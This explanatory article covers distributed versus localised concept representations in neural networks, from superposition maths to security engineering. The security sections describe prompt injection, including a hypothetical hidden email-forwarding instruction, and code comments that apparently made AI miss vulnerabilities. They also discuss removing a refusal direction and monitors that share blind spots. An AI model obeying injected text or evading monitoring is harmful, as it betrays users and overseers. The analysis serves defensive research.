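# Distributed and localised representations in neural networks, and why the difference matters for security engineering

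## What does it mean for a concept to be distributed or localised?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples and stores what it learns as numbers, often billions of them. The representation of a concept, such as French text or deception, is localised if the concept depends on few of the network's units, and distributed if it depends on many, which usually serve other concepts too. Neuroscientists and psychologists argued about whether the brain's representations are localised or distributed long before language models existed. The question now matters in practice because a localised concept looks easier to find, monitor, alter or remove.

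Both definitions leave open what counts as a unit, and much of the confusion around the terms comes from there.

### The parts of a network

A neuron is one unit of a network. For a given input it outputs a single number, its activation. A typical neuron computes its activation by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the products and passing the sum through a simple function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every input.

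Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a vector, a list of d numbers that can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes each neuron as one axis of that space, at right angles to all the others. Most directions in the space don't line up with any axis. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each neuron in the layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the strength of whatever the direction represents.

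Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A layer usually has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons, processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original input vector and everything earlier layers have added, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They also count each entry of this vector as a neuron. Finally, a set of weights called the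 readout turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

The older terms are easiest to explain with neurons that are either on or off. A code assigns a pattern of active neurons to each item, and *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* (Földiák, 2002) classifies codes by the fraction of neurons active at once. In a local code, only one neuron is active for each item, much as each letter has its own key on a keyboard. In a sparse code, a small fraction of the neurons are active. In a dense code, about half are active on average, as in the ones and zeros a computer uses to store a letter.

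Ten neurons can represent 10 different items if exactly one is active at a time. If exactly three are active, they can represent (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 items, and if any pattern is allowed, 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For a hundred neurons, the three figures are 100, 161,700 and about 10³⁰.

Capacity has a price, and Földiák's comparison of the codes sets out most of it:

| Code | Items for ten neurons | Interference | Generalisation | Fault tolerance | Items shown at once |
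|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 | none | none | none | unlimited |
| Sparse | 120 (three active) | controlled | good | high | several |
| Dense | 1,024 | strong | good | very high | one |

We can check the last column using the three-neuron code. Showing two items at once activates up to six neurons. When six are active, they contain 20 different sets of three, so 18 items that weren't shown also appear to be present. Földiák calls these "ghost" items.

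The fault tolerance column needs two qualifications. A code that used all 1,024 patterns would have no fault tolerance, since one flipped neuron would turn any item into another valid item. Dense codes resist damage because in practice they leave nearly all their patterns unused. Local codes can also tolerate faults. *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) defines a local code as one in which no neuron serves two items, so each item may have a small set of neurons that back each other up. Földiák calculates that duplicating a unit that works 99% of the time raises reliability to 99.99%, if failures are independent.

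### The classic case for distributed codes

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described a scheme in which each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They argued that this scheme has several advantages, and most later work starts from their argument.

Distributed representations let a network recall an item from a partial or faulty description, because part of a pattern activates some units and the connections between units fill in the rest. They also help it generalise. Suppose small changes to the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern teach a network that chimpanzees like onions. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same active units, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions,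 the corrections shift the association onto the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. A local code has no such transfer unless somebody builds it in. When unrelated items share units, the transfer is harmful and is called interference.

It is also easier to add a concept to a distributed code, because this takes only a new pattern over its existing units. A local code needs a spare unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculated that among a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one of them connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million.

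Their least intuitive claim is that units with broader responses can make the whole code more accurate. Each unit responds to a zone in a space of possible features, such as the positions and orientations of an edge, and the zones overlap. With n zones of radius r in a k-dimensional space, the code's accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, so in six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. This "coarse coding" works only while few features are present at once, because the zones can't separate features that are crowded together.

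Hinton and colleagues also tested how damage affects a network. They trained it to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings through 20 intermediate units, and after long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words and did not wipe out any single word. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests with a unit missing, and in 83 of those errors it produced the exact meaning of a different word. They then added noise to the weights and retrained the network on most of the words. Performance on the omitted words improved too, because every weight had helped to store all the words. We can infer little about a modern model from error rates on 20 words, but the recovery of words left out of retraining follows from shared weights at any size.

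The three authors thought that a network or a brain would still keep different kinds of content in separate modules, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

The opposite extreme is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin coined the term around 1969 in a comic story for students, and for decades people mainly used it for a view they accused others of holding. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded single neurons in surgical patients that fired for one celebrity, in some cases for both photographs and the written name. They read this as evidence of sparse coding. A recording of one cell cannot show that no other cell responds to the same person, and Földiák had already pointed out that nobody knows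 how such a cell would respond to pictures the experimenters did not show.

### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that placing all these codes on one line from local to distributed hides two separate strategies, using an example of coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

Four colours and four shapes combine to make sixteen objects. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object. A second code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square activates two of them. Olah calls this composition, where the object is distributed but each feature has its own neuron. A third code numbers the objects from 0 to 15 in binary and needs only four neurons. No neuron represents a particular object, colour or shape, and objects share neurons because there are too few for each to have its own. This is superposition,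 which in a network means representing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

The strategies draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. A group of m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in every combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can be no larger than m. If only one item occurs at a time, the neurons can represent 2ᵐ items. Real features fall between these cases because most are absent most of the time, which leaves unused patterns that a network can use to represent more features. Thorpe's fourth code works this way, with one pair of neurons together representing green and another pair representing square.

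Olah's point weakens the 1986 list of advantages, or at least means that one can't claim all of them at once. Composition lets a network generalise to new combinations, and superposition lets it represent more items than it has neurons, but a network that uses more of one has less of the other.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder draws a related distinction, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises. A representation can be "extended", meaning that many units represent each item, or "superposed", meaning that several items use the same units (a looser sense of the word than Olah's). Suppose a hundred neurons fire only for French. The concept is extended, so it survives the loss of a few neurons, and an engineer can remove it by switching off all hundred without harming other concepts. If instead five neurons represent French and each also represents twenty other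 concepts, French uses far fewer neurons, but removing it does more damage. "Distributed" often refers both to how many units a concept uses and to how many concepts a unit represents, although these are different quantities.

### Neurons, directions, layers and weights

Olah also mentions, but sets aside as trivial, a sense of "distributed" in which the code is a rotated version of a local one. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions do not line up with the neurons. For two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂, one concept might be a₁ + a₂ and another a₁ − a₂. Each concept involves both neurons, and each neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated concepts. Because the two directions are at right angles, anyone who knows them can separate the concepts perfectly.

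The rotation matters to anyone who has to find the concept. An engineer can test neurons one by one, but there are infinitely many directions, so finding the right one generally takes an additional trained tool, as Mueller and colleagues note. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model from 2024. For 82% of the learned features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Each of these features is localised to one direction even though it is distributed across neurons.

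The proportion also depends on how one counts features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, a similar tool that imitates an MLP using sparse features. Only a small fraction of the learned features matched a single neuron, but in late layers these made up over half of all feature activations. A network can therefore have many rarely active features spread over neurons and a smaller number of frequently active ones that nearly coincide with single neurons.

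A concept can also be distributed or localised across layers and token positions. Because the residual stream carries its contents forward, a concept may lie on one direction in each layer and still be present in dozens of layers, several of which have contributed to it. Removing it at one layer does not stop a later layer from writing it again. Across token positions, information may instead be localised, staying at a single position until an attention head retrieves it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. In their larger base models, the second layer's attention at a closing bracket put about 98% or more of its weight on the matching opening bracket.

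The remaining scale is the weights. An activation pattern shows that a concept is present for the current input, while the weights enable the network to produce that pattern. Hinton and colleagues say that in their networks, a pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere, and each connection strength helps to store many patterns. So a concept can lie along a single direction in the activations even when the weights that compute it are scattered through the network and also help compute other things. Monitoring a model therefore requires only its activations, whereas unlearning, which removes a piece of knowledge from a trained model, has to change the weights.

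### Measuring the spread

For a direction, the spread over neurons can be a number. Let a₁, a₂, … be the direction's weights on the neurons of a layer. The participation ratio is

(Σa²)² / Σa⁴.

If all the weight is on one neuron, with a = 1 for that neuron and 0 elsewhere, the ratio is 1²/1 = 1. If k neurons have equal weight c, the ratio is (k·c²)² / (k·c⁴) = k. If k neurons have uneven weights, the ratio is between 1 and k. For example, weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 involve four neurons, but the ratio is 12²/84, or about 1.7, because one neuron has most of the squared weight.

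Physicists use the same formula to measure how many sites a wave occupies, as in *Localized and delocalized modes on random geometric graphs in 1D* (2025). *Species survival and scaling laws in hostile and disordered environments* (2016) treats it as roughly the number of sites with significant weight, and notes that rescaling the whole vector leaves it unchanged. Rescaling a single neuron does change it, so all the neurons should first be on a common scale. A random direction in a layer of d neurons has a ratio of about d/3, so the natural baseline is d/3 rather than d.

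In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons of the residual stream in 12 language models with randomly rotated axes. They fitted weights to predict linguistic properties, such as grammatical correctness or the pleasantness of a word, from the standardised activations, and measured how unevenly the weights were spread across the axes. Their measure, excess kurtosis, equals d divided by the participation ratio, minus 3, when the weights average zero. A random direction scores about 0 and a more localised one scores higher. In every model the weights were more concentrated on the real neurons than on the rotated axes.

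*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that features have a reason to line up with neurons in layers with a "privileged basis", such as those in an MLP. The residual stream has no such basis because it doesn't apply a function to each entry separately. But the alignment is weak. When de Varda and colleagues matched single neurons across different models, the average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after random rotation, and the best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than either. Neurons are therefore somewhat special axes, but most of the structure does not follow them.

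### Readable from the network, used by the network

What a concept "depends on", in the definitions at the start, can be tested in two ways. A concept is readable from a set of activations if a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations, can predict it. The network uses the concept there if changing those activations changes what the network does. Mueller and colleagues express use as an indirect effect, which is the difference in output between running the model with a component at its natural value and running it with that component set to another value. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats probing as a measure only of available information.

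Olah's coloured shapes show that a probe can detect a concept even when the code has no feature for it. In the local code, each object has its own neuron. The code has no feature for red, but a probe can construct one by adding up the four neurons for red objects, and so detect red without error.

In trained networks, the gap between what the activations encode and what the output expresses can be large. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had given the wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance level. Information can also appear in the activations earlier in training than in the output. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found this in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with public training checkpoints, whose activations encoded whether a subject was singular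 or plural along a direction that the readout did not yet pick up.

Sharma and colleagues tested both properties on the same networks in their bracket experiments. A probe could read the depth of nesting, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder tasks. Ablating (switching off) the directions that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy on those tasks. Masking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while masking a random link cut it by 0.014. Further interventions suggested, however, that the depth directions help to compute where the attention points. The networks were also tiny, with two layers of one head each, and a single matching token determines the answer in this task, which favours a localised mechanism.

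Ablation can also miss parts that a network uses, because when researchers switch off an attention head, other heads sometimes take over its work. Mueller and colleagues report this from several studies. A large drop in performance after an ablation is good evidence that the network was using the part, but no drop may mean either that the part was unused or that other parts took over.

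## Why do security engineers ask how distributed a concept should be?

Security engineering is the practice of designing systems to keep working as intended when someone tries to make them fail. Engineers who plan only for accidents can rely on averages. The average error rate that Hinton and colleagues measured with one unit missing is a fair guide to what happens if a unit breaks at random, but a poor one if an attacker chooses the unit, because the attacker will look for the one whose loss does the most damage.

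As Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, AI systems can misbehave badly with no attacker present. Attackers can also construct inputs that produce a result they choose. A security engineer therefore wants to know what someone could make a system do, as well as what it usually does. In ordinary software, reading the code helps to answer that. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is knowing where its concepts are and which parts of the network use them.

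### How the question came up

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small nonprofit that studies the security of machine learning. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), BIML co-founder McGraw tells Rik Farrow that he studied AI and cognitive science in the 1980s, published on a recurrent network in 1989, and then joined Cigital, which was developing ways to find security flaws in code automatically. After retiring, McGraw went back to the machine-learning literature and concluded that the people writing it knew nothing about security.

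In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) sorted attacks into six kinds, by whether the attacker manipulates or extracts something and whether the target is the input, the training data or the model. They also offered a "working hypothesis on representation" that understanding these attacks requires control over a network's hidden representations, and that better representations could make the network more secure.

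Their main example is the adversarial input. Raw data contain a lot of variation that is irrelevant to the task, and a network learns some of it. This becomes entangled with the relevant information in the network's distributed representation, so an attacker can add faint noise to a picture of a turtle and make the network classify it as a rifle. They compare this with deblurring a photograph. If the blur has shrunk one component of the image to a hundredth of its size, restoring that component means multiplying it by 100, along with any noise in it. They thought machine learning should do something similar to careful deblurring methods, which weaken or discard such components.

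They did not test the hypothesis. Nor is entanglement with noise the same as being spread over many neurons.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) raises the question of degree. It divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and lists 78 risks. One risk listed for the model component is "representation fluidity". A network that generalises well has a somewhat fluid representation, unlike the brittle symbolic programs of earlier AI, but "the real trick is determining how much fluidity is too much". Fluidity here means a balance between generalisation and specificity, not a count of neurons, though the two are connected because shared units help a network generalise.

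BIML addresses the question more directly in two other entries in the same analysis. In one, it warns that a network "crammed too full of overlapping information" may suffer catastrophic forgetting, where new learning wipes out old. In the other, it recommends word2vec, which represents each word as a pattern over shared units, rather than "one-shot encoding", evidently meaning one-hot encoding, a local code with one unit per word. BIML therefore prefers a distributed code to a local one but warns against too much overlap, and it gives no way to decide how much is too much.

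In January 2024 BIML published a second analysis, which lists 81 risks of large language models. More than a quarter of them come from a lack of visibility into the model, according to Dark Reading (2024). That March, McGraw called for "a science of representation" in a conversation with Farrow and said it might study sparseness, distributedness and locality, among other things. McGraw said BIML had ideas about this but was not yet willing to stand behind any of them.

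McGraw put the question plainly in a 2026 episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, which he hosts. His guest, Tim Schulz, runs Starseer, a company that makes tools for inspecting AI models. Schulz said that smaller models tend to have their concepts compressed together, while larger ones have more redundancy. McGraw replied that "we still don't know how distributed something should be" and that security engineers were learning about it the hard way. Schulz expected answers to many such questions within a year. Starseer would benefit if customers believed that, and McGraw sits on its advisory board, according to the speaker's biography for his talk *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). These interests are a reason to discount the forecast, though McGraw's question doesn't depend on it.

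### Applying design principles to the inside of a network

Many of the principles that security engineers use go back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. BIML's 2020 analysis adapts ten principles in this tradition to machine learning, but applies them to whole systems. When it recommends compartmentalisation, it treats the entire model as one compartment, alongside the datasets, the learning algorithm and the other components. Applying the principles to concepts inside the model is an inference, and in places the analogy is weak.

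Under the principle of least privilege, each user or component gets only the access it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. McGraw and colleagues point out that a system no longer needs its training data once training ends, and that users may need only an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs. Inside a network, least privilege could mean enabling a capability, such as knowing how to make a toxin, only for users entitled to it. An operator could switch that knowledge off for other users if it depended on a few units that served no other purpose. If those units also supported ordinary chemistry, the operator would have to either disable some of that chemistry too or leave the toxin knowledge available to everyone.

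Current transformers provide little to build on here. On the podcast, McGraw described the architecture as a "read everything buffer with no internal privilege boundaries". An attention head can draw on any earlier token, whether from the operator's instructions or from a web page the model is summarising. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in text the model will process. The model then becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider doesn't have.

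Compartmentalisation limits damage by dividing a system into isolated parts. A concept confined to a few units would be easier to seal off, whereas errors in one concept can leak into others when they share units. But a concept can be localised without being isolated. McGraw and colleagues warn that logical boundaries in a machine-learning pipeline often make poor trust boundaries, and that engineers have to create trust boundaries separately and explicitly. The warning applies to a direction that happens to represent deception, since any layer can write to it and every later layer can read it. A localised concept in an ordinary network lacks the protection of what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "protected subsystem", whose data only its own procedures can reach and which other programs can enter only at designated points.

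Simplicity is valued partly because it helps people understand a system. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to choose an algorithm based on how well they understand it as well as how accurate it is. A localised concept is easier to check. In the earlier French example, changing the five shared neurons could disturb up to 100 other concepts, and an engineer would have to check them all. But a network needs many more neurons if each concept has its own. If Schulz is right about small models, a network with fewer parts may be harder to inspect.

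Defence in depth means using several different controls, so that one catches what another misses. A concept that appears in many layers gives engineers many places to attach a probe, but those probes are fairly similar controls. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both read the same direction at different depths, an attack that hides the concept from one will probably hide it from the other, and nearly 10% may get past both. Combining one internal monitor with a filter on the model's output would probably work better, because the two use different information. A localised concept helps by giving the internal monitor a clear target.

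The best argument for distribution is that it can avoid a single point of failure, meaning a part whose loss stops the whole system. Reliability engineers try to avoid such parts, though this principle isn't on BIML's list. If a model's refusal of dangerous requests depends on one direction, an attacker who can alter the model only has to remove that direction. If many units could each produce the refusal on their own, disabling it would take more work. Sharing units with other concepts doesn't by itself provide this protection.

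McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that their principles sometimes conflict, as they do here. An engineer wants dangerous knowledge to be easy to remove and safeguards to be hard to remove, so the right degree of distribution may differ from one concept to another within a model.

### Five tests

The principles lead to five questions that an engineer can ask about a concept and answer with evidence:

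1. Can an engineer find every unit the concept depends on? A probe that reads the concept isn't enough, because the network may not use what the probe reads.
2. Can a monitor detect the concept while the model runs, even if someone is trying to hide it? False alarms matter as much as misses. McGraw and colleagues list "cry wolf" as a risk, since people ignore a system that raises too many alarms, and a 1% false-alarm rate on a million harmless requests a day means 10,000 alarms.
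3. Can an engineer change or remove the concept without side effects, and does the change last? The law may require this when someone asks a company to delete their data. BIML's 2020 analysis considers such a deletion difficult without retraining the model, which is often too expensive.
4. Does the concept keep working under damage or attack? The useful measure is how many parts have to fail, or how much effort an attacker has to spend.
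5. Can developers confine the concept by design, deciding before training where it will be and keeping it out of everywhere else?

A concept can pass some of these tests and fail others. It may be easy to monitor, for example, but hard to remove.

When the engineer and the attacker have the same access to a model, making concepts easier to remove also makes the model easier to attack, because deleting a dangerous skill and deleting a safeguard are the same operation. The engineer would struggle to keep an advantage by hiding the safeguard's location. One of BIML's ten principles is that hiding secrets is hard, and anyone who downloads a model with published weights can search it for as long as they like.

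### Why a benchmark can't settle the matter

BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that no benchmark measures security, which is a reason to ask these questions rather than just compare models' scores on a security benchmark. Publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, and most benchmarks measure narrow performance. BIML also cites UC Berkeley researchers who found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. Even a legitimate high score on security tasks, such as finding bugs, would show that a model is good at those tasks, not that the model itself is secure.

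BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on one common kind of bug and on penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. If the testers fail, the customer learns only that those testers didn't find a way in. The industry later added analysis of code and design, and then standards for how companies develop software. The security writer Bruce Schneier called BIML's paper a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026). Fortune (2026) also described a field with overlapping frameworks and no agreement on what it would mean to measure an AI system's security.

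*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes replacing simple pass rates with calibrated probabilities and defining risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, so that scores relate to what happens when people use a model. This approach works better for accidents than for attacks. Suppose a model fails on one request in 10,000, at random. Someone who makes ten requests a day will see a failure about once every three years. An attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who learns from each attempt will probably need fewer.

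Knowing where a model represents its concepts wouldn't give engineers a meter for measuring its security, and BIML expects no such meter to exist, whatever engineers do. Inspecting the model could still provide evidence that testing it from outside can't, as reading code did for software.

### Securing the system around the model

Perhaps engineers don't need to understand a network's internals at all. In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, Grossman (2026) argues that security has been bolted on in every category of cybersecurity, for a sensible reason, and that designing it in from the start is reasonable advice with significant limits. The idea of securing a program from outside is old. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them, which doesn't require anyone to understand the program.

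Suppose an assistant reads email and drafts replies, and an attacker sends it a message with a hidden instruction to forward any password-reset emails. If the assistant has no permission to send email and its owner reviews each draft, the attack fails unless the owner approves the forwarded message. This is true whether the network represents forwarding with one neuron or ten thousand. In its 2020 analysis, BIML advises engineers who use complicated algorithms to build security controls around them.

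Some researchers also doubt that explanations will come from inside the network. In another 2026 episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, the computer scientist Giovanni Vigna said he treats language models as black boxes and expects explanations to come from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. McGraw objected that the written reasoning could be false. Vigna agreed that this was a new challenge and called research on the internals "very important".

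For many everyday risks, limiting what a model can do is the right place to start. McGraw likened a model with tools to an insider who may have too much privilege. But people give agents that privilege because it makes them useful, and without it there is often little reason to use the model.

Outer controls are also poor at catching harm that looks like normal output. Vigna helps run a hacking contest whose organisers wanted programs with flaws that people could find and AI could not. They added comments to the code saying that it had no vulnerability, or that finding one would endanger national security, and in some cases the AI then failed to find the flaw. Any sensible set of permissions would allow a model to answer "no flaw found". If the model had recognised the flaw and not reported it, a monitor on its activations might have detected this. Vigna gave no success rate, so the example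 shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

### Who can look inside

Finding, monitoring or removing a concept in these ways requires access to the model's activations or weights. In their 2019 paper, McGraw and colleagues described a range of access, from white-box systems, which are fully open source and trained on public data, to black-box systems, which return an output for each input without showing what happens in between. Many systems fall between the two, such as one that combines an open model with private training data.

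Most organisations rent their models and have close to black-box access to them. Schulz recalled a meeting at Verizon in about 2024, where security staff asked what records they would have if a model began to misbehave. The machine-learning engineers offered API logs. The security staff had expected enough traces to piece together cause and effect, closer to what other systems provide. TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* reports a more general version of this complaint from McGraw, who thinks that users of black-box models have little ability to manage the flaws inside them, and that open models carry these risks too.

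Running a model on one's own premises doesn't always make it possible to inspect it. Schulz described a planned local version of Google's Gemini that would erase its memory if anyone tampered with it. Small models that run on a customer's own devices usually allow inspection, but the customer then has to protect the weights from modification.

Security researchers have started to use this kind of access. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* describes a method prepared for Black Hat USA 2026. The method looks for activation patterns linked to elements such as "create content" and "personal information" and combines them into logical rules. A customer who rents a model can't apply such rules unless the provider exposes its activations. Schulz expects providers to expose some of their models' internals eventually. Until they do, customers have to rely on the provider's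 tests and on controls around the model.

Wider access also creates risk. BIML's 2020 analysis recommends black-box access for users who need nothing more, because a person can abuse any extra privilege. McGraw similarly told Schulz that attackers who can see a model's internal state can also adjust it to make the model behave worse.

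## Why do networks spread concepts over many neurons?

Training reduces a network's error, whether or not an engineer can interpret the result. When there are more useful concepts than neurons, and most of the concepts are absent most of the time, sharing neurons among concepts usually gives a lower error than leaving some concepts out. The clearest demonstration is a network small enough that we can work out its error by hand.

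### A model of compression

*Toy Models of Superposition* treats the question as one of compression. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A matrix of weights W compresses the list to h = Wx, which has only m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The network then tries to rebuild the original list using the same weights in reverse:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of n adjustable constants called biases. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The matrix WᵀW contains the overlaps between these directions, so if directions i and j overlap, feature j contributes to the network's estimate of feature i, which is called interference.

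Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Because the data are synthetic, the researchers know the true features, which nobody knows for a language model.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing the m most important features at right angles and dropping the rest. Storing any extra feature adds more error through interference than it removes. The ReLU changes this because it makes some interference harmless. If a single active feature pushes the estimate of an absent one below zero, the ReLU sets that estimate to zero, which is correct. A negative bias can let the ReLU remove small positive errors too, although it also shrinks the estimates of active features a little.

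### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is independently active with probability p, and when it is active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Suppose the features share the dimension with weights +1 and −1, and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two estimates are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is absent, the estimates are 0.6 and 0, which are both correct. If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.2, the estimates are 0.4 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the squared errors of the two estimates add up to 1/3 on average when both features are active. This happens with probability p², so sharing the dimension adds an average squared error of p²/3 overall.

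The alternative is to give x₁ the whole dimension and always output the mean, p/2, for x₂. The loss is then the variance of x₂, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing gives a lower loss when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which is when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with the alternative, about nine times as much. At p = 0.01, the alternative's loss is about 99 times as much.

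The threshold also depends on importance. If the second feature has importance I < 1, sharing is better only when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). For a feature a tenth as important as its partner, the threshold is 0.16.

Whether two features should share a dimension depends even more on how often they are active together. If that happens with probability q, sharing adds an error of q/3. The error is therefore zero if the features never appear together, and rises to p/3 if they always do, because q then equals p. An error of p/3 is always worse than the error from dropping one of the features.

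*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for any number of features. Adding a feature opposite an existing one removes error proportional to p and adds error proportional to p². So some superposition is always better than none when features are independent and rarely active.

The benefit depends on the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a linear reading of h leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer (it is about 5% at p = 0.1 in the case above). An engineer who used a linear probe to measure the strength of x₁ would therefore get a poor estimate, even though the network recovers x₁ almost perfectly. A threshold on h would still work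 for detecting x₁, since h is positive whenever x₁ is the only active feature.

### What trained toy networks do

Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds these arrangements without help. *Toy Models of Superposition* varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and how often the features were active from always to 1% of the time, training ten networks at each setting. The second feature was absent, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself, and the outcome switched abruptly as the settings changed. The paper calls this a phase change because a small change in conditions can alter which arrangement is best, much as a small drop in temperature can turn water to ice.

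With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the results were:

- When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others.
- At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs.
- At 90% sparsity it stored all five in a pentagon.

For larger networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the paper calculates what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. It divides the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of the squared projections of all the features onto that direction, including the feature's own. The result is 1 for a feature with no overlaps, 1/2 for one in an opposite pair, 2/3 for one in a triangle and 2/5 for one in a pentagon. The trained features clustered at such fractions instead of spreading out evenly. The paper describes some of this structure as "too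 elegant to be true" and says it is probably partly peculiar to the toy model.

The effect of features appearing together looks more likely to carry over, because it follows from the error that interference causes. Networks put features that always appeared together in training at right angles where there was room. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions, as the calculation above predicts.

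Guo and colleagues tested the same model with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width m increased, the networks stored more of the features, until they stored all of them. At every width, they stored more features than they had dimensions.

The width a network needs to store n features grows in proportion to E × log(n/E), where E is the average number of features active at once. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this expression equals 265, and the actual width is some constant multiple of that. Doubling n raises the expression to 300, while doubling E raises it to 461. A network can therefore store a very large number of concepts with fairly little width, provided each input involves only a few of them.

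When some features were more frequent, the networks stored the rare ones last. Frequent features also got a larger share of the dimensions and suffered less interference. If language models behave the same way, a concept that is rare in the training data will have a noisier representation than a common one, or none at all. This would be a problem for security engineers, because many of the concepts they most want to monitor are rare. But the result comes from a toy model with independent features, and how much a concept matters to the training error doesn't depend only on its frequency in text.

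### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

Language models have thousands of dimensions, so they have far more room for concepts than a two-dimensional pentagon does. A space with d dimensions has only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but when d is large it has vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. For random directions in d dimensions, it is a sum of d products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. The probability that its size exceeds some limit ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N random directions form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below e^(dε²/4), there is some chance that every pair stays within the limit, which means that such a set of N directions must exist.

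For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives e²⁵, or about 72 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular. This is a lower bound, and it is weak in smaller spaces. For d = 1,000 it guarantees only 12 directions, although a 1,000-dimensional space has 1,000 exactly perpendicular axes.

A network with room for 72 billion directions can't use them all at once. If k other features are active in d dimensions, each with a strength of about 1 and an overlap of about 1/√d, their errors add up to roughly √(k/d). In 10,000 dimensions, 100 active features produce an error of about 0.1, which a bias can mostly filter out. With 10,000 active features, the error is about 1, as large as the signal.

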